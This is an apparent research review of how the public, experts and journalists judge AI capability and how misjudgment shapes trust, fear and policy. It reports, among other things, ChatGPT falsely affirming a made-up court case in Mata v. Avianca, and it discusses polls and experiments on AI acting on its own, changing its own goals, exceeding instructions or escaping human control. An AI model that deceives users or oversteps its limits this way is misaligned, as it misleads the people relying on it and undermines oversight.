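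When the polling company repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. OpenAI had published its solution to a Millennium Prize problem earlier that month, but the survey doesn't establish that this caused the rise.

The survey also asked what AI would be able to do by 2027, so researchers will soon be able to score both groups' forecasts. Until then, Todd's scoring of past forecasts gives some reason to trust the staff over the public, because AI experts did better than the public. However, the staff may share company leaders' overoptimism.

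### When experts are more hopeful than the public

Surveys of experts from outside a single company also show a gap, mainly in how much good experts and the public expect AI to do. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compared AI experts with 5,410 US adults surveyed in August 2024, and found that the two groups differed widely in their enthusiasm and predictions. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) charts results that appear to come from the same survey. Over the next 20 years, 84% of experts expected AI to have a positive impact on medical care, compared with 44% of the public. For schools, the figures were 61% and 24%.

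These answers are weak evidence of what people think AI can do. When asked about work, 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 19% of experts expected more jobs and 33% expected little change. Anyone who expects AI to replace workers must think it can do much of their work, so the public, though less hopeful about jobs, may well rate AI's abilities more highly than experts do.

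In the Anthropic survey, by contrast, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was much the same whether or not they worked at Anthropic. Experts and the public may therefore disagree about how fast AI will improve but agree about what would happen if it did.

### People who overrate their own work with AI

People who are familiar with AI aren't necessarily better at judging what they achieve with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and required them to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once on each problem.

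They got 13.0 of the 20 right on average but thought they had got 16.5. They may have thought too highly of ChatGPT, of themselves, or of both. Fernandes and colleagues also asked people what they would score with and without AI, and compared their results with those of an earlier group who had solved the same problems unaided. Together, these figures give a rough way to separate the two errors.

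| | What participants expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 11.6 | About 10 (the earlier group) |
| Score with AI | 16.0 | 13.0 |
| Gain from AI | 4.3 | About 3 |

By this calculation, a little over half of the error came from people overrating their own reasoning, and the rest from expecting too much help. But this assumes the AI adds to the person's own ability, and many participants don't seem to have used it that way. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which covers the published version of the research, reports that most people rarely sent more than one prompt per question. They often pasted in the problem and accepted the answer. Someone who does that gets the AI's score whatever their own ability, so if they misjudge their score, they have misjudged the AI. Participants' guess for ChatGPT working alone was also 16.5, which fits this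 explanation.

The published version covers two experiments with about 500 people. The researchers promised participants extra money for judging their own performance accurately, but those who used AI still overestimated how well they had done.

People with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. This doesn't show that learning about AI makes people worse at using it, because the researchers measured literacy with a questionnaire on which, as HIIT describes the result, people *considered themselves* AI literate. Someone who overrates their knowledge of AI may well overrate their test score too, without either causing the other. An objective test of AI knowledge would help to rule this out, as would giving a random half of the participants a course on AI.

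Even real technical knowledge might not help much here, because knowing how a language model works doesn't tell you whether its answer to a particular logic problem is right. To judge that, you have to be able to solve the problem or at least find the flaw in a bad solution.

### Matching the expertise to the judgment

Subject knowledge is the most useful kind of knowledge for judging a particular answer. Gor and colleagues' trivia players mostly relied on it when their AIs disagreed. Expertise doesn't guarantee good judgement, though, since practising lawyers often failed to pick the piece of AI-written legal work that was meant to be better. Steyvers and colleagues also found that people who only think they know a subject may do no better than anyone else.

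Heavy use should help people learn what a system does well and badly, but only if they find out which answers were right, as some of Jones and colleagues' participants did. Programmers get this feedback many times a day when their code fails its tests, but someone who asks a chatbot for the causes of the First World War may never find out whether the answer was right.

People who work on AI seem better than the public at judging how fast it will improve, though their stake in the answer is a reason to discount the most optimistic of them.

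None of these kinds of expertise lets people reliably judge how much time AI saves. METR suggests surveying managers or people who study productivity, because they may be less biased than the workers. A programmer could also copy METR's method by listing the week's tasks in advance, tossing a coin for each to decide whether to use AI, and timing them all.

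## How journalists judge AI and what readers take from their reports

Most people will never read a METR study or run a trial of their own. They learn what AI can do from the news, so one reporter's mistake about a model can mislead thousands of readers. Reporters rarely have time to test a model thoroughly either. They rely on limited evidence of different kinds, and each kind can make a report too favorable or too harsh.

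| What the reporter has | How it can make AI look too capable | How it can make AI look too weak |
|---|---|---|
| A company's announcement | The company chose which results to publish | The reporter dismisses a real advance as marketing |
| A demonstration | It may show the best of many attempts | One slip on stage may seem typical |
| A benchmark score | The test may be tidier than real work | The test may consist of questions that models are known to fail |
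| A short trial | A few easy questions all go well | The reporter may use a free or outdated version |
| A quote from an expert | The expert may have a stake in the product | The expert may know only older systems |
| A striking failure | Strange output can make a system seem to have a will of its own | A rare mistake spreads widely because it is funny |

News coverage of AI largely follows company announcements. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the media researcher Felix Simon says that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. He also thinks they focus on big releases and underestimate the effects AI already has. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, sees a lack of follow-up reporting on whether a product worked and whether anyone adopted it. Without follow-up, mistakes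 in both directions go uncorrected, whether the story was about a product that later flopped or a failure that the company fixed a month later.

### How reporters check what they are told

In *From Hype to Reality*, Fermiano and Goerg (2025) surveyed 90 journalists in 32 countries for the Pulitzer Center, which trains reporters to cover AI. The journalists' most common sources of information about AI were other news sites (63%) and academic journals (49%). About a third followed tech companies' posts on social media. If the first report on a new model gets something wrong, later reports may well repeat the error.

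In the survey, 53% of journalists said a lack of training prevents in-depth reporting on AI in their region, and 51% named a lack of understanding of basic AI concepts. The respondents had volunteered, and only half had ever written about AI, so they may not be typical of journalists who cover it regularly.

Fermiano and Goerg also interviewed 12 experts on AI and its effects, most of them wary of AI or openly critical. The experts said that journalists often rely on press releases and company events, and that outsiders find it nearly impossible to verify developers' claims. That is true of models a company hasn't released, but anyone can question a public chatbot. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* mentions that the BBC tested AI tools itself and found that they often distorted the content of articles.

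Skeptical reporters can depend just as much on what others tell them. One of the 12 experts described journalists who know they are supposed to worry about some AI product and call to ask, "could you just kind of tell me why this is bad?"

The most detailed account of how journalists handle AI claims is Kuai's *Navigating the AI Hype* (2025), based on interviews with 18 journalists in China in 2024. They said events such as summits, product launches and new regulations prompted most of their AI stories. They looked for academics and well-known industry figures to quote, but the experts contradicted one another. One journalist had heard some experts say AI was far from human-level thinking and others imply it was close, and found it hard to tell who was right. The journalist said that in such cases the newsroom might leave out some views, especially any that seemed too radical.

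This keeps cranks out of the news, but it can also make coverage too cautious. *AI 2027* sounded radical when it came out, yet it was among the more accurate forecasts that Todd scored.

Another of Kuai's interviewees, a journalist at a local newspaper, tried AI writing tools with colleagues and thought most of the results "read like bullshit". The journalist wondered whether this was because they had used a free version, the problem Mollick complained about.

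An article also may not show what its author believes. A news agency journalist told Kuai that the agency's reports lean towards AI's benefits because AI is supposed to transform many industries. A journalist there who privately thought little of AI might still write a glowing story.

There is very little evidence on what reporters who cover AI believe it can do. Researchers have mostly studied only their articles. Just two of Kuai's 18 interviewees specialized in technology, and there seems to be no similar recent study of specialist AI reporters in Western countries. The Pulitzer Center survey asked mainly about AI's effects and regulation. Dutch journalists interviewed for *On Controlled Change* (2025) were well aware of AI's limits, but they were discussing it as a tool for their own work. Nobody seems to have asked AI reporters to predict how a model will do on a set of tasks and then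 checked the predictions, as Dreyfuss and Raux did with the public.

### What the articles show

Most of this research measures tone. Tone, like people's hopes and fears about AI, is a poor guide to beliefs about what AI can do. For example, a story warning of mass layoffs is negative but assumes that AI is very capable.

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to code the tone and moral of 8,924 articles about AI. Twelve English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East published the articles between January 2022 and September 2024. Piper and Pearman estimated that 33% of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions.

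But the North American outlets were negative about other subjects too. Piper and Pearman also coded 4,000 articles from the same search that weren't mainly about AI, and 41% of the North American ones were negative. North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to have a cautionary moral, but accounting for their more negative tone reduced the gap to 5 points. A reader in Toronto who compares AI news with the rest of the paper may therefore get a more positive impression of AI than one would expect from these figures alone.

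Danish business coverage was more positive. For *Covering AI in Danish business* (2026), Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg collected 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies and coded the headlines and subheadings by hand. They judged 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. Few of the articles were about companies that used AI little or not at all. If companies that tried AI and gave up also get little coverage, readers will hear mostly about the projects that worked.

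Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, came closer to studying what articles say about capability. Three trained coders read 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. They recorded whether each article emphasized benefits or costs, including whether it said AI worked well or fell short. They also noted whether the people quoted had a stake in the product, either from selling it or from developing it at a university.

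| Who the article quoted | Articles | Emphasized benefits | Emphasized costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The choice of sources may not have caused these differences, since the subject of a story may also influence whom a reporter interviews. A reporter covering a product launch will talk to the people who made the product, while one investigating a biased hiring program will look for its critics. Even so, someone who reads mainly about launches will hear mainly from people who want the product to succeed.

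About 57% of the articles said that some AI system worked well, and 53% mentioned shortcomings. The *Wall Street Journal* emphasized benefits in 58% of its articles and costs in 27%, while the *Washington Post* emphasized benefits in 29% and costs in 50%. Subscribers to the two papers could have formed quite different impressions of AI in the same year.

All these articles appeared before ChatGPT, so the percentages may not describe coverage today. Journalists were still quoting many people from tech companies in early 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of the *New York Times*' AI coverage from that period worked in the commercial tech industry. Like Anthropic's staff, these people may be well informed but aren't neutral.

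None of these percentages measures the accuracy of the coverage, because Piper and Pearman, Vestergaard and colleagues, and Vicsek and colleagues didn't compare the articles' claims with tests of the systems.

### How coverage overstated GPT-3 and then neglected its successors

Individual cases can show how a report departs from its evidence. In September 2020, the *Guardian* published an essay headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The "robot" was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had introduced a few months earlier.

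According to a note below the essay, GPT-3 wrote eight essays from instructions and an opening passage that people had given it. The newspaper's editors then combined the best parts of each, cutting some lines and paragraphs and rearranging others. They said they could have run any one of the eight whole, but readers saw only the combined version and couldn't judge that for themselves.

The *Guardian* disclosed that the essay was the best of eight attempts, improved by professional editors, but someone who saw only the headline would have thought that GPT-3 could write a publishable essay unaided. Like a pass@4 score, the published essay is a poor guide to what a user should expect from one try.

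Over the next two years, the press instead underestimated AI, more by neglecting it than by denying its abilities. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported that the model could translate, answer questions and do simple sums after seeing only a few examples. Later models retained this ability and improved on it. But Vicsek and colleagues found fewer articles about AI in the three American newspapers in 2021 and early 2022 than at the peak in 2019. More of the articles they read expressed disappointment in AI than made grand claims for it, though most did neither. The grand claims usually took up only a sentence or two and came from people building the product.

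Reporters had reason to be wary. In 2021, the *New York Times* called IBM's Watson, once expected to do great things, "a sobering example of the pitfalls of technological hype". In 2022, researchers said it was time to reset expectations in a *Wall Street Journal* article headlined "Tech giants pour billions into AI, but hype doesn't always match reality".

ChatGPT, which ran on an improved version of GPT-3, came out that November. Vicsek told Corvinus University of Budapest that generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, was technologically mature well before 2022 but received relatively little press attention. The *Journal*'s article was right that some companies exaggerated, and ChatGPT made up facts too. But readers who took its advice and lowered their expectations of AI in general would have been badly prepared for what came out a few months later.

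### Whether humanlike words mislead readers

Critics of AI coverage often object when reporters describe models with words for human minds, such as "thinks" or "hallucinates". They say these words feed hype and lead readers to expect humanlike abilities. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 people in the United States.

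Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. The researchers had edited each text into two versions with the same content. One version states that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety tests work and whether AI is good for society.

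The wording made no substantial difference. Hou and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the Bayes factors favored no effect on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other, whether AI will be as good as human teachers.

The evidence was weaker for language models alone. The data favored no effect on seven measures and were inconclusive on five. The question about teachers gave weak evidence that humanlike wording made a difference, but one weak result among 13 could easily be due to chance.

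The other 97 participants read excerpts about the dangers of AI, one of which suggested that it might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they thought AI was worse for society than they had before, and they had less confidence in safety testing. A single reading can therefore change some opinions, so the experiment could have detected a large effect of wording on at least those opinions. The result for safety testing is less certain because participants answered different questions about it before and after reading.

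But the alarming text didn't seem to make AI look more capable. The data favored no change on a combined measure of whether readers expected AI to match or replace people at work.

These results suggest that replacing "thinks" with "processes" would not by itself correct readers' expectations. The articles critics complain about may still mislead readers, because their humanlike words often accompany exaggerated claims, whereas Hou and colleagues deliberately kept the claims the same. They also studied only descriptions of AI. When Dreyfuss and Raux made the AI itself seem human, more people gave it every task.

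The questions also didn't cover everything readers might misjudge, such as how often a current model gets things right. The ones closest to capability were about whether AI would equal doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years.

A single session also can't test the effect of years of reading. By 2026, most participants had probably seen AI described in human terms many times, so a few more pages may have added little. Even the version of the text about language models with less humanlike wording referred to "today's AI boom", and the term "artificial intelligence" itself compares machines with people.

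## What misjudgment does to trust, fear of AI and policy

A wrong belief about AI has consequences only if it changes what someone does. Suppose a small business uses AI to read receipts. Checking a receipt costs 50 cents of an employee's time, and an uncaught error costs $20. If checks catch every error, checking saves money when more than 2.5% of receipts contain an error.

| True error rate | Rate the owner believes | What the owner does | Cost per receipt | Cost with a correct belief |
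|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | Checks nothing | $0.80 | $0.50 |
| 1% | 4% | Checks everything | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| 10% | 5% | Checks everything | $0.50 | $0.50 |

The first owner overestimates the AI and is harmed by errors that nobody catches, while the second underestimates it and spends resources on checks that aren't worth making. The third owner's estimate is the least accurate, but it does no harm because an accurate one would lead to the same decision.

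### Using a chatbot to add two numbers

People also lose time by using AI for tasks they could do faster themselves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* reports three preregistered studies of this, with 2,691 participants. The tasks were short, such as naming an Olympic medalist or adding 27 and 56. One group predicted how the tasks would go, and another group did them.

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
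| Share of all tasks on which people use AI | 33% | 47% |
| Share of the easier tasks on which people use AI | 20% | 38% |
| Time AI saves per task | 56 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Mental effort AI saves, on a seven-point scale | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The 7.5 seconds could be due to chance. On the easier tasks, people randomly assigned to use AI took 70 seconds, while those working alone took 60. People estimated their time alone about right, but they expected a task to take 43 seconds with AI when it took 86. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, and waiting for the answer and reading it took most of the rest.

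Even if a chatbot adds 27 and 56 correctly every time, using it can take longer than doing the sum in your head. People may notice how fast the answer appears and forget the time they spend asking for it, much as the programmers in METR's study seem to have done.

Using AI also made people more likely to choose it again. The researchers randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also more likely to think AI was faster. The experiment covered only one session, however, and some participants may have taken the first tasks as a hint about what the researchers wanted.

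The gap between 33% and 47% is less certain because the first group had no chatbot in front of them and said how they would prefer to do each task, which isn't quite a forecast.

### Errors that nobody checks

An unchecked AI error can do a lot of harm. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline, and the resulting brief cited court decisions that didn't exist. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it said yes. In June 2023, the judge ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. The lawyer who used ChatGPT told the court he hadn't realized it could make up cases, so he had misjudged the system as well as failing to check its output.

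By November 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed about 500 similar court cases involving material that AI had made up. The database can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. It also doesn't show what each person believed, since someone who knows that AI invents cases may still skip the check to save time.

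Wrong AI answers can also mislead experts who would have been right on their own. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites 2023 research in which incorrect AI output led radiologists away from correct decisions.

### How a better AI can lead to worse work

Qi and Wang argue mathematically that overestimating AI can cancel out improvements in it. In their model, a worker with limited time decides how much effort to put into each project. More effort makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects.

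In a simplified example with invented numbers, a worker has 40 hours and can spend either two hours on each of 20 projects or one hour on each of 40.

| | Success rate with two hours each | Successful projects | Success rate with one hour each | Successful projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI | 90% | 18 | 40% | 16 |
| New AI | 92% | 18.4 | 44% | 17.6 |

Two hours is the better choice with either AI. But suppose the worker thinks the new AI raises the one-hour success rate to 60%. The worker then expects 24 successes from quick work and switches to it, but gets only 17.6, which is fewer than before even though the AI has improved.

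If the new AI really does raise the one-hour rate to 60% but the worker doesn't believe it, the worker keeps spending two hours on each project and gets 18.4 successes instead of 24. Performance still improves, but much less than it could. In Qi and Wang's model, too, overestimation can make a better AI harmful over a certain range, while underestimation only slows the gains. Underestimation can even raise a company's profit, because the company pays for AI on every project and a cautious worker takes on fewer projects.

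The model shows only that this can happen. Qi and Wang mention the payments company Klarna, which publicized a chatbot that could do the work of hundreds of customer service agents and later brought people back. Klarna said it did so because AI's speed needed to be combined with human empathy and service quality. The company may have overestimated the chatbot, or it may have judged the chatbot correctly but misjudged what customers wanted.

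Evidence that underestimating AI deprives people of useful help is also indirect. Qi and Wang cite a survey in which 62% of employees called AI significantly overhyped, although 86% said they weren't using AI tools to their full potential. But employees who leave a tool's features unused aren't necessarily missing anything, and neither are people who don't use AI at all. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 38% of US adults never used AI in everyday life in November 2025, down from 51% in April.

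Surveys show that people who trust AI more are also more willing to hand work over to it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted an AI agent one point more wanted about half a point more automation, on a five-point scale. This is a correlation between answers to the same survey, so it can't show that raising trust would make people delegate more. People wanted the least automation in mental health and emotional support, which fits the general preference for a human when a task seems personal.

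### Why a capable AI can be more frightening

People who think more highly of AI's abilities aren't necessarily less afraid of it. Someone who thinks self-driving trucks are bad at driving will worry about crashes, but if they decide the trucks are good at it, they may worry about truckers' jobs instead. Fraud, cyberattacks and loss of control are also more worrying if AI is competent.

People seem to worry more about their jobs when AI can do more of their work. In *What is Work For?* (2026), 40% of white-collar workers said they were worried that AI would replace them, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Earlier waves of automation mainly threatened routine manual work, whereas language models are better at office tasks. This is only a correlation, and white-collar workers may simply read more about AI.

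Believing that AI is capable may not always make people more afraid of losing control of it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) estimates that 23% of people who strongly agree that AI makes life easier are very concerned about it becoming uncontrollable, compared with 64% of those who reject the idea. But "makes life easier" measures usefulness as much as capability, and a person who thinks AI is powerful and dangerous might well disagree that it makes life easier.

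What people fear also depends on which failures they notice. Li and colleagues gave 960 participants scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one, Waso says that no African country starts with "K". In another, it suggests a recipe containing nuts for someone with a nut allergy. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in an answer, such as made-up facts, but often missed those that came from the developers' earlier choices, such as how to collect data. When Waso reproduces long passages from a paywalled news article, for example, the user gets a useful answer and may see no failure.

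People who judge risk by visible errors may therefore become less worried as those errors disappear, even if the other problems remain. Li and colleagues didn't test this, since they surveyed people only once.

### What the autumn polls measured

Several polls in September 2026 found widespread concern about AI in the United States. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

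In an Associated Press and NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Fear of AI and hope for it often go together. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but Americans were also optimistic about AI's scientific advances. Both views make sense if people expect AI to be very capable.

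The polls can't show that AI's mathematical breakthroughs that month caused these fears. In February, 63% of adults had already said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). That is close to September's 64%, but opinion may still have changed between the two polls. Pew's percentage is of all respondents, including the 16% who were not sure, and would be 75% without them.

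Politics seems to matter too. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. AI improved just as much for both groups, so its progress alone can't explain the difference. The two groups may have followed different news or trusted the government to different degrees.

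None of these questions measured how capable people thought AI was. A person could fear for human survival because they expect extremely capable AI, or because they expect governments to give unreliable AI control of weapons.

### Experiments that try to change what people believe

To find out whether beliefs about AI's capability cause fear or support for regulation, researchers have to change those beliefs and measure the effects. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tried this in March 2024 with 2,440 US adults, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Some participants were given no forecast. Each of the others read one saying that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060.

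Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, and none of the forecasts meaningfully changed support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found 2060 more believable. If readers didn't believe that AI would soon be able to do their jobs, the experiment doesn't show how they would react to a near-term forecast they believed.

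People may find a demonstration of AI more convincing than a forecast. Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of language models doing the core task each worker performed most often. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as regulating AI or taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react when an AI seems more independent. Across four experiments, 2,702 people read about a fictional assistant called Corion. In the first, one version of Corion could turn itself on and change its own goals, while the other could do neither. The independent version raised people's belief that AI may be harmful by about half a point on a seven-point scale. It didn't significantly raise support for banning advanced forms of AI, and there was also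 no effect of independence on that support across the four experiments combined.

Both versions of Corion could do the same work, including calculations and summaries, so the result is about what an AI does without being asked rather than how well it does it. The bans also fit the threat poorly, since one concerned AI-enhanced humans. Someone alarmed by an assistant that turns itself on might prefer a rule requiring an off switch.

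People can also change their views on AI policy without changing their views of what AI can do. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictional political statement that AI and automation would raise productivity and create jobs, and others read one saying they would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. Both statements implied that the technology was powerful, but the optimistic one reduced support for political intervention by 2.6 percentage points, while the pessimistic one increased it by 6.7 points.

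The policies promised in the two statements also differed, so some readers may have agreed with the policy instead of reasoning from the forecast. Support for a policy also doesn't always lead to action. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition about AI, but only about 3% did.

These experiments provide little evidence that persuading people AI is more capable will reliably make them want more regulation. Their expectations of how AI will affect their own lives may matter more. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them and existential risk had the least.

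### The same evidence in opposing arguments

In political debate, each side uses the evidence that best supports its case. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) begins with AI companies' stated goal of building systems that outperform people at almost every mental task. It calls for a ban on developing such systems until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organized the statement, also published a survey in which nearly three-quarters of US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI.

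*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, also expects AI to be extremely capable, comparing its potential to an industrial revolution and a renaissance happening at once. But it concludes that the United States should remove rules that slow development, so that the country gets the benefits first and doesn't lose its lead to China. The plan also acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, and it calls for research on this.

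A different argument against drastic limits relies on AI's shortcomings. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that passing a bar exam is very different from practicing law. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, which would leave time to respond, and they prefer measures that help society withstand accidents and misuse. AI's mathematical results of 2026, which came after the essay, don't refute it, because a system can prove a theorem long before hospitals and courts reorganize their work around AI.

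The same evidence can support either side of the debate over AI regulation. Benchmark gains may suggest that AI will soon be hard to control, or that a country would be foolish to fall behind. Supporters of regulation can cite a chatbot's ridiculous mistake to argue that companies release unsafe products, while opponents can cite it to argue that talk of superintelligence is absurd. When an AI agent exceeds its instructions, one person may see an early warning and another may see an ordinary software fault.

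Ortutay and Sanders report that in 2026 even leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump objected that China would gain an advantage. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) attributes similar arguments against regulation to Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, who was then the White House's AI adviser or had recently left the job.

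### When better measurements would settle the argument

Two senators might disagree about a law to restrict advanced AI because one expects AI to do most office work by 2030 and the other thinks it will still need constant help. Their disagreement is about capability, so better tests could narrow it, and by 2030 they will know who was right.

Two people who both expect AI to do the work may still disagree about risk. One might put the chance of losing control of it at 10% and the other at 0.1%. A benchmark score is little help in deciding who is right, because we can't tell from a system's skill what it will try to do or how well people can stop it.

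They might agree that the chance is 1% and still vote differently. One might think no medical advance is worth that risk, while the other might think a long delay would cost too many lives. Measuring AI more accurately wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

In practice, technical disagreements about AI are hard to separate from disagreements about policy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that experts who wanted to build more powerful AI as fast as possible held different technical beliefs from those who didn't want anyone to ever build AI with general human-level abilities. The experts' technical beliefs may have led to their policy views, or they may have accepted the technical claims that suited the policy they already favored. Short readings didn't significantly change their beliefs.

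Surveys of the public give clearer signs that values matter. Ortutay and Sanders report that most Democrats and Republicans agreed on protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Republicans were more likely to give high importance to economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm. People can be hopeful about AI and still support regulating it. Among those who thought AI would be very good for the country, 43% said the government hadn't regulated it enough, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*.

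In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, most preferred mandatory safety standards to both no regulation (78% to 8%) and a ban on more powerful systems (66% to 21%). The institute campaigns for AI safety, and "safety standards" sounds reasonable to almost anyone who doesn't know what the standards require. The poll also can't show whether the voters were right about the risks.

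Correcting people's beliefs about AI could move their policy views in either direction. Someone who learns that AI is more capable than they thought may want stricter limits, or may want their country to build it faster. Someone who learns that it is less reliable may stop worrying about superintelligence but want tighter rules for its use in hospitals.

The two sides also disagree about which mistake would be worse. Supporters of strict limits argue that if AI escapes human control, people may not get a second chance to regulate it. Supporters of light regulation argue that needless limits would delay medical treatments and economic growth, and might let a less cautious government take the lead. The owner of the receipts business can compare 50 cents with $20, but governments have no agreed figure for the harm from either mistake.

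## Which ways of describing capability improve people's judgment

A description of AI can change people's opinion of it without improving their judgment. If a warning lowers people's confidence in all of a chatbot's answers equally, they may overestimate it less or start to underestimate it, but they will be no better at telling which answers are wrong. A useful description has to improve calibration (how closely people's confidence matches the AI's accuracy), discrimination (how well they tell right answers from wrong ones) or the decisions they make, and it can improve one without the others.

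### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

A chatbot's tone would be more informative if it depended on the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues tested a rule that does this with two thresholds:

- If model confidence is at or below the lower threshold, the explanation begins "I am not sure".
- If it is between the two, the explanation begins "I am somewhat sure".
- If it is above the upper threshold, the explanation begins "I am sure".

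Participants read explanations whose wording was unrelated to the model's confidence. The researchers then kept only the responses where the wording happened to match that confidence, presumably about a third, and compared them with responses from people who had read default explanations. In this comparison, matching the wording to the model's confidence improved both calibration and discrimination, though no participant used a chatbot that followed this rule.

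The simulation may understate the benefit. The phrase "I am not sure" carried no information in the participants' session, so they had no chance to learn to use it. People who used a chatbot that followed the rule might learn to pay more attention to its wording.

But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. This makes sense for people who don't know the subject. Suppose the model's answer to a four-option question has a 40% chance of being right. The other three options share the remaining 60%, so they average 20% each. Someone with no other information should keep the model's answer even after learning that it is probably wrong. Learning that would help them more if they could look the answer up or ask an expert.

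### Confidence labels that help or mislead

Labels can also do little good if they don't match the quality of the advice. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. A label on each piece of advice described the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident.

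The confidence label was helpful on eight puzzles, where it showed high confidence in right advice or low confidence in wrong advice. It was misleading on seven, where it showed low confidence in right advice or high confidence in wrong advice. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice on puzzles with helpful labels, but by only 2 points on puzzles with misleading ones.

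Misleading confidence labels led people to reject right advice and accept wrong advice. When right advice was labeled low-confidence, people whose first answer was wrong rejected the advice more often than they took it. When wrong advice was labeled high-confidence, people whose first answer was right were more likely to give it up, though most of the time they kept it.

The 20 points include the benefit of the advice as well as the labels. Everyone saw the labels, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. Each puzzle also had the same label for every participant, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles. The helpful labels were more reliable than any real system could make them. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong one time in ten when it is 90% confident, but on the eight helpful puzzles, high-confidence advice was always right.

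### What a model's hedges are worth

Real models hedge much less reliably. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had people score how confident thousands of hedged answers sounded. The researchers then trained a small program to predict those scores and used it to rate how confident models' answers to factual questions sounded. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini, averaged over three sets of questions. Lower calibration error and higher AUC are better.

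| How the model conveyed its confidence | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Its ordinary wording | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Its wording when told to hedge if unsure | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| A percentage | 0.31 | 0.78 |

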